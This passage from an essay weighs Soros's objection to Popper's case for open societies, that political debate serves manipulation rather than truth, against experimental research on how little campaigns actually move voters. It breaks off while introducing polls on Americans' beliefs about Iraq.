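# AI persuasion and the search for truth in democratic debate: Soros's objection to Popper

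## What did Popper expect open debate to achieve?

An open society is one whose members can criticize its institutions and policies and change them without violence. The French philosopher Henri Bergson introduced the term in 1932, as Royer and Matei (2023) recount in *Open Society Unresolved*, and the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) made it famous with *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper defended the open society partly because people make mistakes, and free criticism lets them find and correct those mistakes. The financier George Soros later objected, in the lecture *Open Society* (2009), that Popper had taken for granted that people debate politics in order to understand reality, when much political debate is meant to manipulate voters. Soros had human campaigners in mind, but large language models, AI systems trained on text that can hold a conversation,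 now also argue about politics with ordinary voters, and researchers have begun to measure how much these systems change people's opinions. The strength of Soros's objection depends on what Popper claimed debate could achieve, which was less than readers often suppose.

### Fallibility and criticism

Popper decided to write *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in March 1938, on the day he heard of the invasion of Austria, and wrote it in New Zealand, finishing in 1943. He wanted to explain why totalitarian ideas attracted so many educated people, and he traced part of their appeal back to Plato. In Plato's ideal state, philosophers rule because they possess the truth. Popper preferred Plato's teacher Socrates, who called himself a seeker of truth and thought a statesman wise only if he knew his own limitations. If even the wisest ruler may be wrong, other people have to be free to criticize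 him.

This view of knowledge came from Popper's philosophy of science. He held that a scientific theory is a conjecture that goes beyond the evidence. Favourable observations never prove it, but a failed prediction can refute it. In his view, science advances because scientists propose theories, look for errors in them and replace the ones that fail. The most rational beliefs, on this account, are those that have best survived criticism. Popper extended this attitude to moral and political claims and called it critical rationalism.

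Popper wrote, in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2017), that a statement is true if it corresponds to reality. He rejected the idea that truth is whatever society, the majority, an interest group "or perhaps television" puts forward, and feared that such relativism would open the way to a propaganda of lies. But he distinguished truth from certainty, since someone can hold a true belief without any guarantee that it is true.

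Popper also firmly rejected the optimistic doctrine that truth is manifest, which holds that truth may be hidden but that people can recognise it once it is revealed. In passages quoted by The Living Library, he credits this doctrine with inspiring modern science and liberalism, since people who can see the truth for themselves need no authority to give it to them. But in a 1954 address to the Mont Pelerin Society, an association of liberal thinkers, he said that truth is hard to come by. In an extract reprinted by Cafe Hayek (2017), he says the search for truth requires imagination, trial and error, and the gradual discovery of our own prejudices through both of these and through critical discussion.

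Popper expected open debate to expose errors, slowly and with effort. This is a weaker belief than the one *Democracy is not a truth machine* describes and rejects, that true ideas defeat false ones in open debate by their own merit until the people see the truth for themselves. Showing that falsehoods often win arguments refutes that stronger belief, but Popper could accept the finding and ask whether the falsehoods get caught later and whether anyone has the means to catch them.

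### Reform by trial and error

In politics, Popper's version of trial and error was "piecemeal social engineering", in which a reformer looks for the most urgent evil and alters one institution at a time. His examples include health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, budgets to fight a depression, and changes to schooling. He contrasted this approach with Utopian engineering, in which planners draw up a blueprint of the ideal society and then rebuild everything to match.

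Popper argues for working in this way because hardly any social action produces exactly the result its planners expected. Reformers therefore need to hear what went wrong, and the people who suffer from a mistake are best placed to tell them. Even a well-meaning dictator discourages criticism, so complaints do not reach him and he can hardly find out whether his measures work. The Utopian planner is worse off still, because rebuilding a whole society causes many people hardship for a long time. He has to ignore a great deal of protest as unreasonable, and he will silence the reasonable protests along with the rest.

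Small reforms also make mistakes easier to trace. If a government changes one institution and something goes wrong, it has a fair idea of the cause, whereas a government that changes everything at once cannot tell which change had which effect. Small mistakes are easier to admit, too, and Popper hoped that politicians might even begin to look for their own mistakes instead of explaining them away. This would bring scientific method into politics, he wrote, because "the whole secret of scientific method is a readiness to learn from mistakes".

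He wrote "might", and the comparison with science is weakest here, because a policy can fail without anyone in power treating the failure as evidence. A review of one of Soros's books in The New York Review of Books makes this objection to both Popper and Soros. It argues that both assume a disastrous policy embodies a mistaken hypothesis, which criticism can correct, but that some policies express a faith that no outcome could count against. The reviewer's example is the influence of apocalyptic religious belief on American foreign policy after 2001. Free speech lets critics of such a policy point to its results, but it doesn't oblige anyone to take them into account.

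### Two defences of democracy

Popper's book contains two defences of democracy that readers often treat as one. The first, the better-policies defence, is that democracy leads to better policies. Popper wrote that only democracy provides a framework that "permits reform without violence, and so the use of reason in political matters". If governments revise their policies as scientists revise theories, policy should improve over time much as knowledge does.

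Popper also argued that democracy lets people dismiss a government without bloodshed. He thought political philosophy should ask how people can organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. Plato had asked who should rule, and Popper thought this had confused political philosophy for over two thousand years. Answers such as "the best", "the wisest" or "the people" all assume that the main task is to put power into the right hands. Popper called a government a democracy if the ruled can remove it without bloodshed, for example by a general election, and a tyranny if they can remove it only by a successful revolution, which in most cases means not at all. He added that he did not care about the labels.

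Popper's defence of democracy as a way to dismiss governments avoids a contradiction that arises when a majority votes to hand power to a tyrant. Someone who believes that the majority should always have its way must oppose the tyrant, because tyranny ends majority rule, and must also accept him, because the majority chose him. Popper instead based democracy on a decision to resist tyranny, without claiming that majorities are wise or entitled to rule. On this view, a democrat may think the voters have made a bad mistake, accept the result for the sake of the institutions, and keep working to reverse it.

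Popper wrote in 1945 that the democratic principle implies only that a bad policy which people can still work to change peacefully is preferable to submission to a tyranny, however wise. It does not imply that a democracy's policies will be right, or even better than a benevolent tyrant's. In an article for The Economist, republished as *From the archives* (1988), he also said that he did not claim the majority would even usually be right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls his theory minimalist because it does not rely on a well-informed public, or on any collective wisdom that an ill-informed public might have.

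### What each defence asks of debate

The two defences differ in what they require of debate, and the idea of truth-tracking helps explain how. A person, group or procedure tracks the truth if it tends to believe or choose what is true because it is true, and would change if the facts were different. Suppose crime fell in a city last year, and two voters believe that it did. One has read the police figures and would believe that crime rose if they had shown a rise, so she is tracking the truth. The other believes it because his party's leaflet said so, and he is not tracking the truth because he would believe it whatever the figures showed.

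The same test applies to a public debate. A government might introduce a charge for visits to the doctor, and the country might argue about whether the charge keeps sick people away. The debate tracks the truth if people would tend to conclude that the charge is harmful when it is and harmless when it is not. If clever campaigning would produce the same conclusion in both cases, the government will be as likely to keep a harmful charge as a harmless one, and free discussion will not have improved the policy. The better-policies defence therefore requires debate to tend towards the truth, although debate can still take many wrong turns, since Popper expected correction to take time.

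The basic form of the dismissal defence holds even if voters learn nothing from debate and simply follow the better advertising campaign. They will often choose poorly, but a government that loses the election still leaves office without bloodshed.

Popper wanted more from elections than a peaceful handover. He argued in *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), first published in Der Spiegel, that a government voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content, and that a party that suffers a heavy defeat must learn from its mistakes or go under. Both effects require votes to depend to some extent on how the government behaves, and Popper thought this link came mainly from voters' experience. In the Economist article, he conceded that voters often misjudge policies, but argued that people who have lived through a party's time in power and felt the effects are at least somewhat qualified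 to judge it. So he wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment" on the government's record, more than a choice between promises.

This argument has considerable merit. Someone who has lost her job knows it without a debate, but she may well need one to work out whether the government was to blame, and a skilled campaigner has plenty of room to sway her on that question. The stronger form of the dismissal defence therefore requires voters to be modestly accurate about their own lives and about who is responsible for what. It does not require debate to settle which economic theory is correct.

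### Propaganda and television

Popper was well aware of propaganda. Much of his case against Plato concerns the rulers' privilege of lying for the good of the city, which Plato compared to a doctor's use of strong medicine. The politician and writer Richard Crossman had thought Plato meant these lies only for the ruled majority. Popper disagreed, and pointed out that Plato hoped the rulers themselves would believe the greatest lie after a few generations, the myth that people are born with different metals in them.

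Popper wrote less about propaganda inside a democracy, but what he wrote casts doubt on any easy faith in public opinion. In the 1954 address, he answered the claim that the public is "responsible to itself", because its mistakes come back to hurt it, by pointing out that the mistaken propaganda of one group of citizens may easily harm a quite different group (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2012). This also matters for his own theory, because learning from experience works badly when a mistake harms people other than those who made it. In the same address, he allowed that public opinion is sometimes shrewder or morally more sensitive than the government, but still called it a danger to freedom unless a strong liberal tradition moderates it (quoted in Cafe Hayek, 2015).

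By 1987 Popper was saying that a parliament elected by proportional representation, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes, mirrors the influence that the parties and their propaganda had on the electorate on polling day rather than the people's views. He used this as an argument against proportional representation, but it seems to apply to every electoral system, since propaganda influences voters under all of them.

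Television alarmed him more. In a conversation with the journalist Giancarlo Bosetti, published in 1994 in *Cattiva maestra televisione* ("television, a bad teacher"), he proposed that everyone who makes television should need a licence. Codeluppi (2020), in *Patente per i media*, explains that people who run television have a responsibility to society comparable to that of drivers and doctors, who must first show that they are fit to drive or to treat the sick. The licence could be revoked if its holder acted against certain principles. According to the passages quoted in *Cattiva maestra televisione*, Popper's reason was that television makers take part in mass education whether they like it or not, and that adults as well as children cannot always tell fiction from reality on the screen. He added that a democracy could not last long once its enemies had fully discovered television's power.

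That warning concerns more than the quality of policy. Voters whom propaganda misleads about a tax may repair the damage at the next election, but they cannot if it persuades them to give up elections. In that case the dismissal defence fails along with the better-policies defence. Popper had allowed for this danger in 1945, in a chapter on Marxism extracted in Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010). He wrote that a policy of protecting democracy must assume that antidemocratic tendencies may be latent among the ruled as well as among the rulers. But the licence is hard to reconcile with the earlier book's warning against giving officials the power to mould minds.

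### Measuring persuasion

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, although philosophers disagree about exactly where it begins.

Most researchers use the same basic design to measure how strongly a message persuades. They recruit a few hundred or a few thousand people and ask each one to rate agreement with a statement, such as "the government should raise the minimum wage", from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). They then randomly assign some participants to receive the persuasive message and the others to a control group, which reads or discusses something unrelated. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including age, party and stubbornness. Afterwards everyone answers the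 question again. Suppose both groups began at an average of 50, and the group that received the message ends at 57 and the control group at 52. The persuasive effect is 5 points, because the control group shows that 2 of the 7 points would have come anyway, perhaps just from answering twice. This is an average change in agreement, so it doesn't mean that 5% of voters switched parties. If half the participants start at 20 and half at 80, and each moves up by 5, the average rises by 5 points but nobody changes sides on the issue. If instead a fifth of them start at 48, the same shift moves that whole fifth across the midpoint. Even those people may not change their vote, because the minimum wage is only one of the things people consider when they choose a party.

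## What exactly is Soros's argument?

Soros chose Popper as his tutor at the London School of Economics, made a fortune as a hedge fund manager, and spent billions of dollars on foundations that promote open societies. For decades he accepted Popper's case for open societies. In the 2009 lecture, he said he began to doubt it when American voters re-elected George W. Bush in 2004. He thought the Bush administration had invaded Iraq on false pretences and violated human rights in its war on terror, and he wanted to know how voters in the world's oldest democracy could have kept it in office.

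Soros gave an answer in a short, polemical newspaper essay from 2007, *From Karl Popper to Karl Rove – and Back*, which Project Syndicate distributed and the Taipei Times printed in full. Rove was Bush's chief political strategist. In his lecture at Central European University in Budapest, Soros tied the objection to a general theory of how thinking relates to reality.

### Two functions of thinking

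Soros explained the theory two days earlier, in a lecture published as *General Theory of Reflexivity* (2012). He says people think both to understand the world, which he calls the cognitive function, and to change it to their advantage, which he calls the manipulative or participating function. A woman who looks out of the window to see whether it is raining is using the cognitive function, and the weather determines what she believes. When she persuades her neighbours to pay for a new drain, she is using the manipulative function, and her intentions change the street. "Manipulative" in this sense covers honest persuasion and ordinary work as well as deceit.

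The two functions can interfere with each other when people's beliefs are part of the situation they are trying to understand. Soros calls this reflexivity. The statement "it is raining" is true or false whatever anyone thinks, but "this is a revolutionary moment" may become true because enough people believe it and take to the streets. Similarly, a bank may fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money.

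The cognitive function makes people's views (v) depend on the situation (s), so v = C(s). The manipulative function makes the situation depend on people's views, so s = M(v). Together they give v = C(M(v)), so people's views depend partly on those same views. Soros concludes that neither function has a truly independent variable. In his view, people therefore cannot know enough to base their decisions on knowledge alone, and events tend to turn out differently from what they intended.

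The circle alone doesn't prove this. Suppose a candidate will win 30% of the vote plus two-fifths of whatever share a published forecast gives her. A forecast of 50% will then come true (30 + 20 = 50), even though it influenced the result. The uncertainty arises when nobody knows how strongly voters react to forecasts, or when their reaction keeps changing. Soros has good reason to think this is common, since an observer can only infer people's views from what they say and do.

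### Why politics differs from science

Natural events happen regardless of what observers believe, so scientists can check their theories against them. In the 2007 essay, Soros adds that in industry, as in science, external reality resists anyone who tries to impose his views on it. A weak bridge stays weak even if its engineer convinces investors that it is strong. But a politician who convinces voters that crime has risen gains their votes whether or not it has. Police figures can prevent this only if someone publicizes them and voters listen.

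Soros thinks Popper missed this difference because he had inherited the Enlightenment's view of reason as a searchlight that illuminates a reality waiting to be discovered. This view worked very well for natural science. Soros calls its extension to human affairs the "Enlightenment fallacy". He says it misled him too, since he applied reflexivity to financial markets for years without noticing that it threatened Popper's argument.

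Soros conflates two things that a campaigner can do. A campaigner can change the facts by changing what people believe, as in a bank run, or can change what people believe about facts that stay the same, as with the crime figures. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained in 2006 that Soros used "reflexivity" for several different processes without clearly distinguishing them. The objection to Popper depends only on voters coming to hold false beliefs about facts that have not changed, so it could be right even if the theory of reflexivity is wrong.

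### The six premises

Soros never numbered his premises, but his essay and lecture contain six claims that researchers can test separately:

1. Campaigners can move voters' perception of reality, towards false beliefs as well as true ones.
2. Money can buy the techniques for doing this.
3. The strongest techniques work below the level of awareness.
4. Respect for the facts is a handicap in the contest for votes.
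5. Reality corrects the manipulator, but only late, after the vote.
6. People who know the techniques can resist them.

Soros himself puts the first claim more strongly, saying that campaigners can "easily" manipulate the electorate's perception. The claim has to be about false beliefs, because good evidence can also change a voter's mind, and Popper would welcome that.

Soros traces the persuasion techniques that money can buy to the late nineteenth century, when businesses found that branding and advertising raised their profit margins. They began to study what motivates customers, test messages and run focus groups, and political campaigners later borrowed these methods. He had made a sharper version of this claim in his 2006 book *The Age of Fallibility*, writing that the Bush administration had improved on Nazi and Communist propaganda by drawing on advertising and marketing (quoted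 in the Los Angeles Times' *A wealth of criticism*). By 2007 he had added cognitive science to the list. If money buys persuasion, the outcome of a debate depends partly on who can pay, and rich campaigns are not right more often than poor ones.

Soros writes that the public is "largely defenseless" when a campaigner arouses emotions by methods that bypass consciousness. But viewers are aware of the messages in all his examples, which include Fox News's slogan "fair and balanced" and the trick of accusing opponents of one's own faults. At most, viewers don't notice how these messages change their opinions.

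The claim that honesty is a handicap comes from the lecture, where Soros says that the Bush administration had a propaganda machine and felt no need to respect the facts. He says this gave it an advantage over politicians who did. He explained the advantage more fully in *My Philanthropy* (2011), arguing that someone who wants a particular law doesn't need to understand reality better to get it, because they can take a "shortcut" by spinning the arguments and manipulating public opinion.

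Soros's main example of late correction is the invasion of Iraq, which he says was meant to establish American supremacy and achieved the opposite. He hopes to build resistance through what he calls inoculation. He wants the media, the political elite and schools to teach the public to reject the techniques by identifying them and by naming and shaming the people who use them.

The first four premises explain why open debate may fail to correct errors. The most important is the claim about honesty. If respect for the facts helped campaigners, honest ones would tend to win even among voters who are easy to sway, and free debate would move towards the truth, much as Popper hoped. The fifth premise explains why Soros thinks truth still matters to a society that can be fooled, and the sixth explains why he thinks the society can do something about being fooled.

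### What Soros concludes

Soros concludes that an open society needs a strong commitment to the pursuit of truth, as well as free speech, free elections and the separation of powers. He thinks Popper took this commitment for granted and that it must become an explicit requirement, which means voters must care about the truth and punish politicians they catch in deliberate deception.

Soros words the negative half of his conclusion carefully. In the essay, he says political debate "does not necessarily" lead to a better understanding of reality, and in the lecture, he says it does not necessarily produce more far-sighted policies than an authoritarian regime would. Popper could accept both statements, since he never promised that a democracy's policies would be right. The two disagree only if manipulation succeeds so often that free debate loses most of its tendency to correct mistakes. No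 argument about the nature of thinking can settle how often manipulation succeeds or how much it weakens that tendency.

Soros still supports the open society and rejects what he calls the post-modern fallacy, the belief that reality is whatever people can be made to believe. His example is a Bush aide quoted by the journalist Ron Suskind. *The Soros Lectures* (2010) gives the aide's words as "when we act, we create our own reality". Soros answers that there is a hard core of reality that nobody can manipulate. He mentions an Aztec ball game whose winners were sacrificed to the gods, and who died even though they may have believed a splendid story about what awaited them.

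Towards the end of the lecture, Soros admits that the state of American democracy does not strengthen the case for open society, and says "I need to find a stronger argument". He finds one in individual freedom, which he values for its own sake, whether or not it leads to good policies. He says freedom mattered in the Soviet Union, where there was no open society. He concedes that its value is not self-evident and that many people in China would rank collective interests above it. No finding about persuasion can undermine this second defence if freedom means only the absence of coercion. But if freedom also means making up one's own mind, techniques that influence people without their awareness threaten this defence too.

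### Are voters easily manipulated?

Soros offers little evidence that manipulative techniques win elections. His essay describes the techniques and names two candidates who lost after their opponents used them, Senator Max Cleland in 2002 and Senator John Kerry in 2004. Both were decorated Vietnam veterans who faced insinuations of cowardice or foul play. Soros doesn't estimate how many votes they would have won otherwise, which he would need to do to show that the insinuations defeated them.

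He comes closer to an argument in *Capitalism Versus Open Society* (2012), a lecture he gave the day after the one on open society. A trader can tell from his profits whether he was right, but there is no generally accepted standard for the public good. Soros says that without one, voters' views are easily manipulated. This doesn't follow, because the lack of a standard means only that no fact will stop the persuader. Other things might, such as party loyalty, habit, distrust of politicians or a rival campaign. People have no objective standard for choosing a football club, but an advertising campaign would still have a hard time getting them to switch.

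Soros's own experience also counts against the word "easily". He spent a lot of money trying to defeat Bush in 2004, as Blume (2006) notes in *Interview with Harvey Blume*, and he thought he had a convincing argument, yet Bush won. In *My Philanthropy*, Soros argues that Bush's opponents were held back by "a lingering attachment to the pursuit of truth". If he is right, voters are easy to move only for campaigners willing to mislead them, and his argument depends entirely on the claim that honesty is a handicap.

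The main weakness of that claim is his choice of examples, nearly all of which come from one side of American politics. He grants that rival groups use similar methods with less money. He also criticises President Barack Obama for painting too rosy a picture of the economy during the recession, though he doesn't accuse him of deliberate deception. Testing whether respect for the facts loses votes would require comparing how often honest and dishonest campaigns win. Soros mostly describes dishonest campaigns that won and honest ones that lost. He says little about dishonest campaigns that lost, and there must have been plenty.

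The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Bush shared the apocalyptic beliefs behind his foreign policy and was not simply manipulating his supporters. A leader who sincerely believes something false can mislead a country without using deceptive techniques, so teaching the public to recognise those techniques will not correct him.

### Does debate need people who want the truth?

Popper was less naive than Soros suggests when he calls the pursuit of truth a hidden assumption of Popper's argument. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, Popper writes that democracy makes it possible to use reason in designing institutions but "cannot provide reason", and that the intellectual and moral standard of the citizens is largely a personal problem. In his 1954 address, quoted by Cafe Hayek, he called the unlimited wisdom of the people's voice a "classical myth". According to the Internet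 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he envisioned an open society whose people and institutions would share the critical spirit of natural science, which is close to the commitment Soros wants to add. Soros would have a stronger objection if he said that Popper recognised the need for this spirit but said too little about what happens without it.

Soros's argument also leaves a gap between the motives of debaters and the result of their debate. He reasons that politicians speak to win elections, so political debate doesn't aim at the truth and need not reach it. But the prosecutor and the defence lawyer in a criminal trial both want to win, and the trial may still expose a false witness because each lawyer has a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's case. Popper explained science similarly in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, arguing that it owes its objectivity to public criticism among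 scientists, who are often as biased as anyone else.

Michael Ignatieff, in *Rethinking Open Society*, describes politics this way. Parliaments make governments justify their measures, judges review official decisions, universities test public claims against research, and the media scrutinise everyone. He lists scepticism, scandal mongering and profit seeking among the media's motives. A newspaper trying to sell copies may expose a lie as effectively as one committed to the truth.

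This is a good but limited reply to Soros. A court punishes perjury and excludes some kinds of evidence, and the jury has to sit through both sides. Election campaigns have far fewer rules, and a voter can ignore one side. Soros tries to close this gap by proposing new ground rules for political debate. He says only that they should resemble scientific method and make the pursuit of truth the test of political views.

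### Can voters still dismiss a government?

Soros calls Popper's case for the open society epistemological rather than political, meaning that it rests on the limits of human knowledge. This leaves out Popper's argument that democracy lets people dismiss bad governments. Soros accepts that argument, and told Blume that he believes in democracy "so that governments can be changed if they don't perform".

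The basic form of this defence survives the objection, because manipulated voters can still remove a government. In 2008 Americans elected a president from the other party, and Soros saw this as a sign that the United States can change course radically when it recognises a mistake. But Popper also wanted election day to be a judgment on the government's record, and here the objection has some force. If Soros is right about 2004, the government persuaded voters that its main policy was sound when it was failing, and they kept it in office for that reason. They turned to the other party four years later, when Bush could not have stood again anyway.

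### Does the remedy assume what is missing?

Soros wants voters to punish deception, but he says American voters don't much mind being deceived. In 2011 he wrote that the public was "positively asking to be deceived" because it demanded easy answers to difficult problems. If so, voters probably won't reward politicians who give difficult answers. He also thinks manipulators do best in hard times, when illusions offer an escape from an unpleasant reality, so the commitment to truth would be weakest when a country needed it most.

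Soros says he added the commitment to truth to his definition of open society as an "explicit requirement", but this does not by itself make voters care about truth. It only means that a country of indifferent voters is not a true open society. Soros acknowledges that the commitment is a value, and in the lecture that followed he argues that social values are highly susceptible to manipulation. By his own account, then, a love of truth is one of the easier things for a skilled campaigner to undermine.

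Soros asks why anyone should pursue truth if manipulation works, and answers that the results will diverge from what the manipulator intended. That is a good warning to a president who wants to reshape the Middle East, but it gives a politician who mainly wants to stay in office no reason to pursue truth. Soros himself says that staying in office is the primary aim of politicians in a democracy. Bush did stay in office, and the failed policy may harm people other than the politician responsible. In the lecture Soros called his answer "decisive", but the word is missing from the published book.

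Soros has two ways out of the circle. The more modest relies on a minority of voters, since he says democracy would work better even if only a small part of the electorate put truth ahead of manipulation. This is plausible in a close election. If 49% of voters are loyal to each party, the remaining 2% decide the result, so both parties have to care what they think. But these voters would need to tell which party was lying, and Soros himself says this takes "a discerning eye", because both sides use similar methods of persuasion.

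Soros's other solution is inoculation, which requires less of people than a love of truth. Most people dislike being tricked, even if they have little interest in politics, and Soros hopes to make them resent the tricksters. This is in tension with his claim that the strongest techniques bypass consciousness. Someone who knows that two lines in an optical illusion are the same length still sees one as longer. But she can judge them to be equal anyway, and a voter who knows how a slogan works might likewise feel its pull and discount it. Experiments are needed to find out whether people actually do this.

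### Lippmann and Schumpeter

The worry about manufactured opinion is older than Soros's essay. The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that citizens respond to pictures in their heads of a world too large to see directly, and that leaders can shape those pictures. He called this the manufacture of consent, and expected psychology and modern communications to make it more effective. The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that the will we see in politics is largely a "manufactured will", which politicians produce by methods much like commercial advertising. He added that no advertisement can sell a bad cigarette for ever, because smokers find out what it tastes like, whereas voters have no equally effective check on political decisions. Soros drew a similar contrast between industry and politics 65 years later.

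Lippmann and Schumpeter responded by expecting less of voters. Lippmann wanted independent experts to supply officials with reliable facts, and Schumpeter redefined democracy as a competition between leaders for votes, which can work even if voters have few ideas of their own. Soros expects more of voters than Popper did, so his argument is weakened more if experiments show that people cannot learn to resist manipulation.

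### Soros on social media and AI

Soros later applied the argument to technology companies. In *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum* (2018), he said that social media companies shape their users' opinions and conduct "without them even being aware of it". He feared that people who grow up with these services may lose what John Stuart Mill called freedom of mind and become easy to manipulate. He said such manipulation had already played an important role in the 2016 presidential election, but again offered no measurements.

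By 2023 Soros regarded AI as the main source of the world's troubles, ahead of climate change and the war in Ukraine. In *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?* (2023), he repeats that people want both to understand the world and to change it in their favour. He says that AI destroyed this simple scheme because it has "absolutely nothing to do with reality". His evidence is that language models hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts. He overstates the problem, since a model that sometimes hallucinates can also answer many questions correctly.

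Soros's political fears in the essay were that AI would help closed societies watch their subjects, and that malicious people would use it to produce disinformation and deep fakes (realistic fabricated images, recordings or videos). He expected trouble in the 2024 American election and wrote that he had no answer to it. He did not consider a chatbot that discusses politics with a voter and answers her objections one by one, or ask whether it would have to lie to change her mind.

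## How well did human campaigners manipulate voters?

In his 2007 essay, printed in the Taipei Times, Soros wrote that the American public had proven "remarkably susceptible to the manipulation of truth". Much research on political persuasion is evidence against this. *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (Badouard, 2026) recounts that since the work of Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s, media sociologists have repeatedly found that messages have little direct effect on opinions. People take their views largely from the groups they belong to. The media reach them indirectly, through "opinion leaders" who follow the news and discuss it with others.

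### Canvassers and letters

Field experiments test persuasion on real voters during real campaigns. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 such experiments with nine that they ran with an American canvassing organisation. In the typical experiment, the organisation recruited voters to an online survey that covered dozens of topics, so that they would not connect it with the campaign. Canvassers then visited them at home, where they argued for a candidate to some and talked about something else to a control group.

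In the earlier experiments, campaign contact during the last two months of a general election moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. A campaign that reached 100,000 people would gain roughly 125 votes. On the most optimistic reading of the data, contact moved one voter in 175, but the researchers' best estimate of the effect is zero.

Campaigns are better at persuading voters when the election is far off. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points, but the gain disappeared within a week. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. That gain had also disappeared by election day, and the same canvassing in the final weeks had no effect, even immediately afterwards.

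Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain much of this. By the end of a campaign, most voters have heard both sides' arguments and have gone back to the party they usually support. Persuasion works better when the ballot has no party labels. Campaigns on ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a law, gained an average of 3.2 points. In a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where every candidate was a Democrat, the canvassers gained about 11 points.

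The old idea that rival campaigns cancel each other out can't explain the small effects Kalla and Broockman found, because opponents did not know which voters were in the control group and so could not respond only to the voters outside it. But the experiments mostly measure the effect of one more contact. Many tiny effects might add up over a whole campaign, and the experiments don't measure the effects of a candidate's positions or news coverage.

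One of the few campaigns that succeeded near election day worked by correcting a mistake. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it. Many of them did not know that their Republican senator often voted the other way. The group wrote to tell them, and his opponent gained about 4 points among them. Kalla and Broockman warn that such a rare result could be a fluke, and they did not sort messages by accuracy, so their evidence can't settle whether honesty puts campaigners at a disadvantage. It does count against the claim that campaigners can "easily" move voters, at least when the choice is between two parties.

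### Advertisements

An average near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for them by testing 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The advertisements changed a candidate's rating by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and for praise, and in battleground states and elsewhere. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found only a small effect on the vote when they randomised Facebook and Instagram advertisements across precincts in Florida.

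These studies test one advertisement or one campaign at a time. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, with the cooperation of Meta, which owns both platforms. About 63,000 people took part, and the average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of Donald Trump. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a change in political knowledge as small as one fifteenth of the gap between people with and without a college degree.

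This is good evidence of what campaigns did in 2020, but weaker evidence of what they could do. Only about a quarter of the presidential advertisements tried to persuade anyone. Nearly half asked for money, and most went to people who already supported the party. The advertisements were also cheap enough that they may have been worth buying. Allcott and colleagues could rule out only gains above 30 net votes per $1,000, and an earlier estimate for television is about six. A rich campaign could therefore still buy a close election, as Soros feared, by manipulating only a small share of voters.

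### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, promised a much more powerful way to influence voters. It obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles, largely through a personality quiz that only about 270,000 people had installed. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told a conference in New York that the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. It might then show a neurotic voter an advertisement about burglars, and a traditional voter one about a father teaching his son to shoot.

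The firm worked for Senator Ted Cruz, who lost the Republican nomination, and then for Trump, who won the presidency. But its executives conceded to The New York Times in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles in the Trump campaign. After investigating the firm, Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that most of its methods were in common use and that some of its staff doubted their accuracy.

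The best-known evidence that personality targeting works comes from advertisements for cosmetics and games. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) inferred people's personalities from what they had liked on Facebook, then showed extraverts and introverts different advertisements for the same beauty products. People who saw the version matching their personality bought about 50% more than those who saw the other. But the campaign produced only 390 purchases from the roughly three million people it reached. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out that Facebook's software had chosen which users saw each version, so the groups may have differed from the start.

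*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested messages on policy issues and used the results to predict which message would work best on which people. The findings were mixed. In one of its two studies, targeting beat the alternatives by 70% or more, though mainly on one of two issues. Targeting people by several traits worked no better than targeting them by one. A campaign can apparently get most of the benefit from a simple trait such as party or age, without a secret psychological profile.

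In the 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues also tested removing only the advertisements that campaigns targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters. This had no reliable effect either. However, averages can miss effects on the groups that campaigns single out. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected these groups, and its title states its finding. Such efforts can affect an election result by keeping people at home, without changing their opinions.

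Careful testing seems to help more than personality profiles. In *What Campaigns Need to Know* (2017), Kalla and Broockman describe how their partner, Working America, ran early experiments to find out which voters responded, then sent its canvassers to those people. In the presidential race in one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. The evidence for such gains rests on stronger assumptions than a randomised experiment does. If the gains are real, Soros is right that money buys persuasion, though mostly by paying for research.

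### What Americans believed about Iraq

Before the invasion of March 2003, large majorities of Americans believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but so did many people in the intelligence agencies. The belief that the Iraqi dictator, Saddam Hussein, had a part in the attacks of September 11, 2001, is a better test of whether voters were manipulated, because those agencies had no evidence for it.

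Several polls tracked the belief that Saddam Hussein was personally involved in the September 11 attacks. Salon's *Why are so many Americans still hoodwinked?* (2006) and Frankovic's *Polls, Truth Sometimes At Odds* reported results from CBS News and The New York Times, and Gallup asked much the same question. Kull, Ramsay and colleagues' *Misperceptions, the Media and the Iraq War* (2003) instead used a question with four possible answers, ranging from direct involvement in the attacks to no connection with al-Qaeda. *Who Really Thinks Saddam Was Personally Involved?* gives a later result from the same polling programme.

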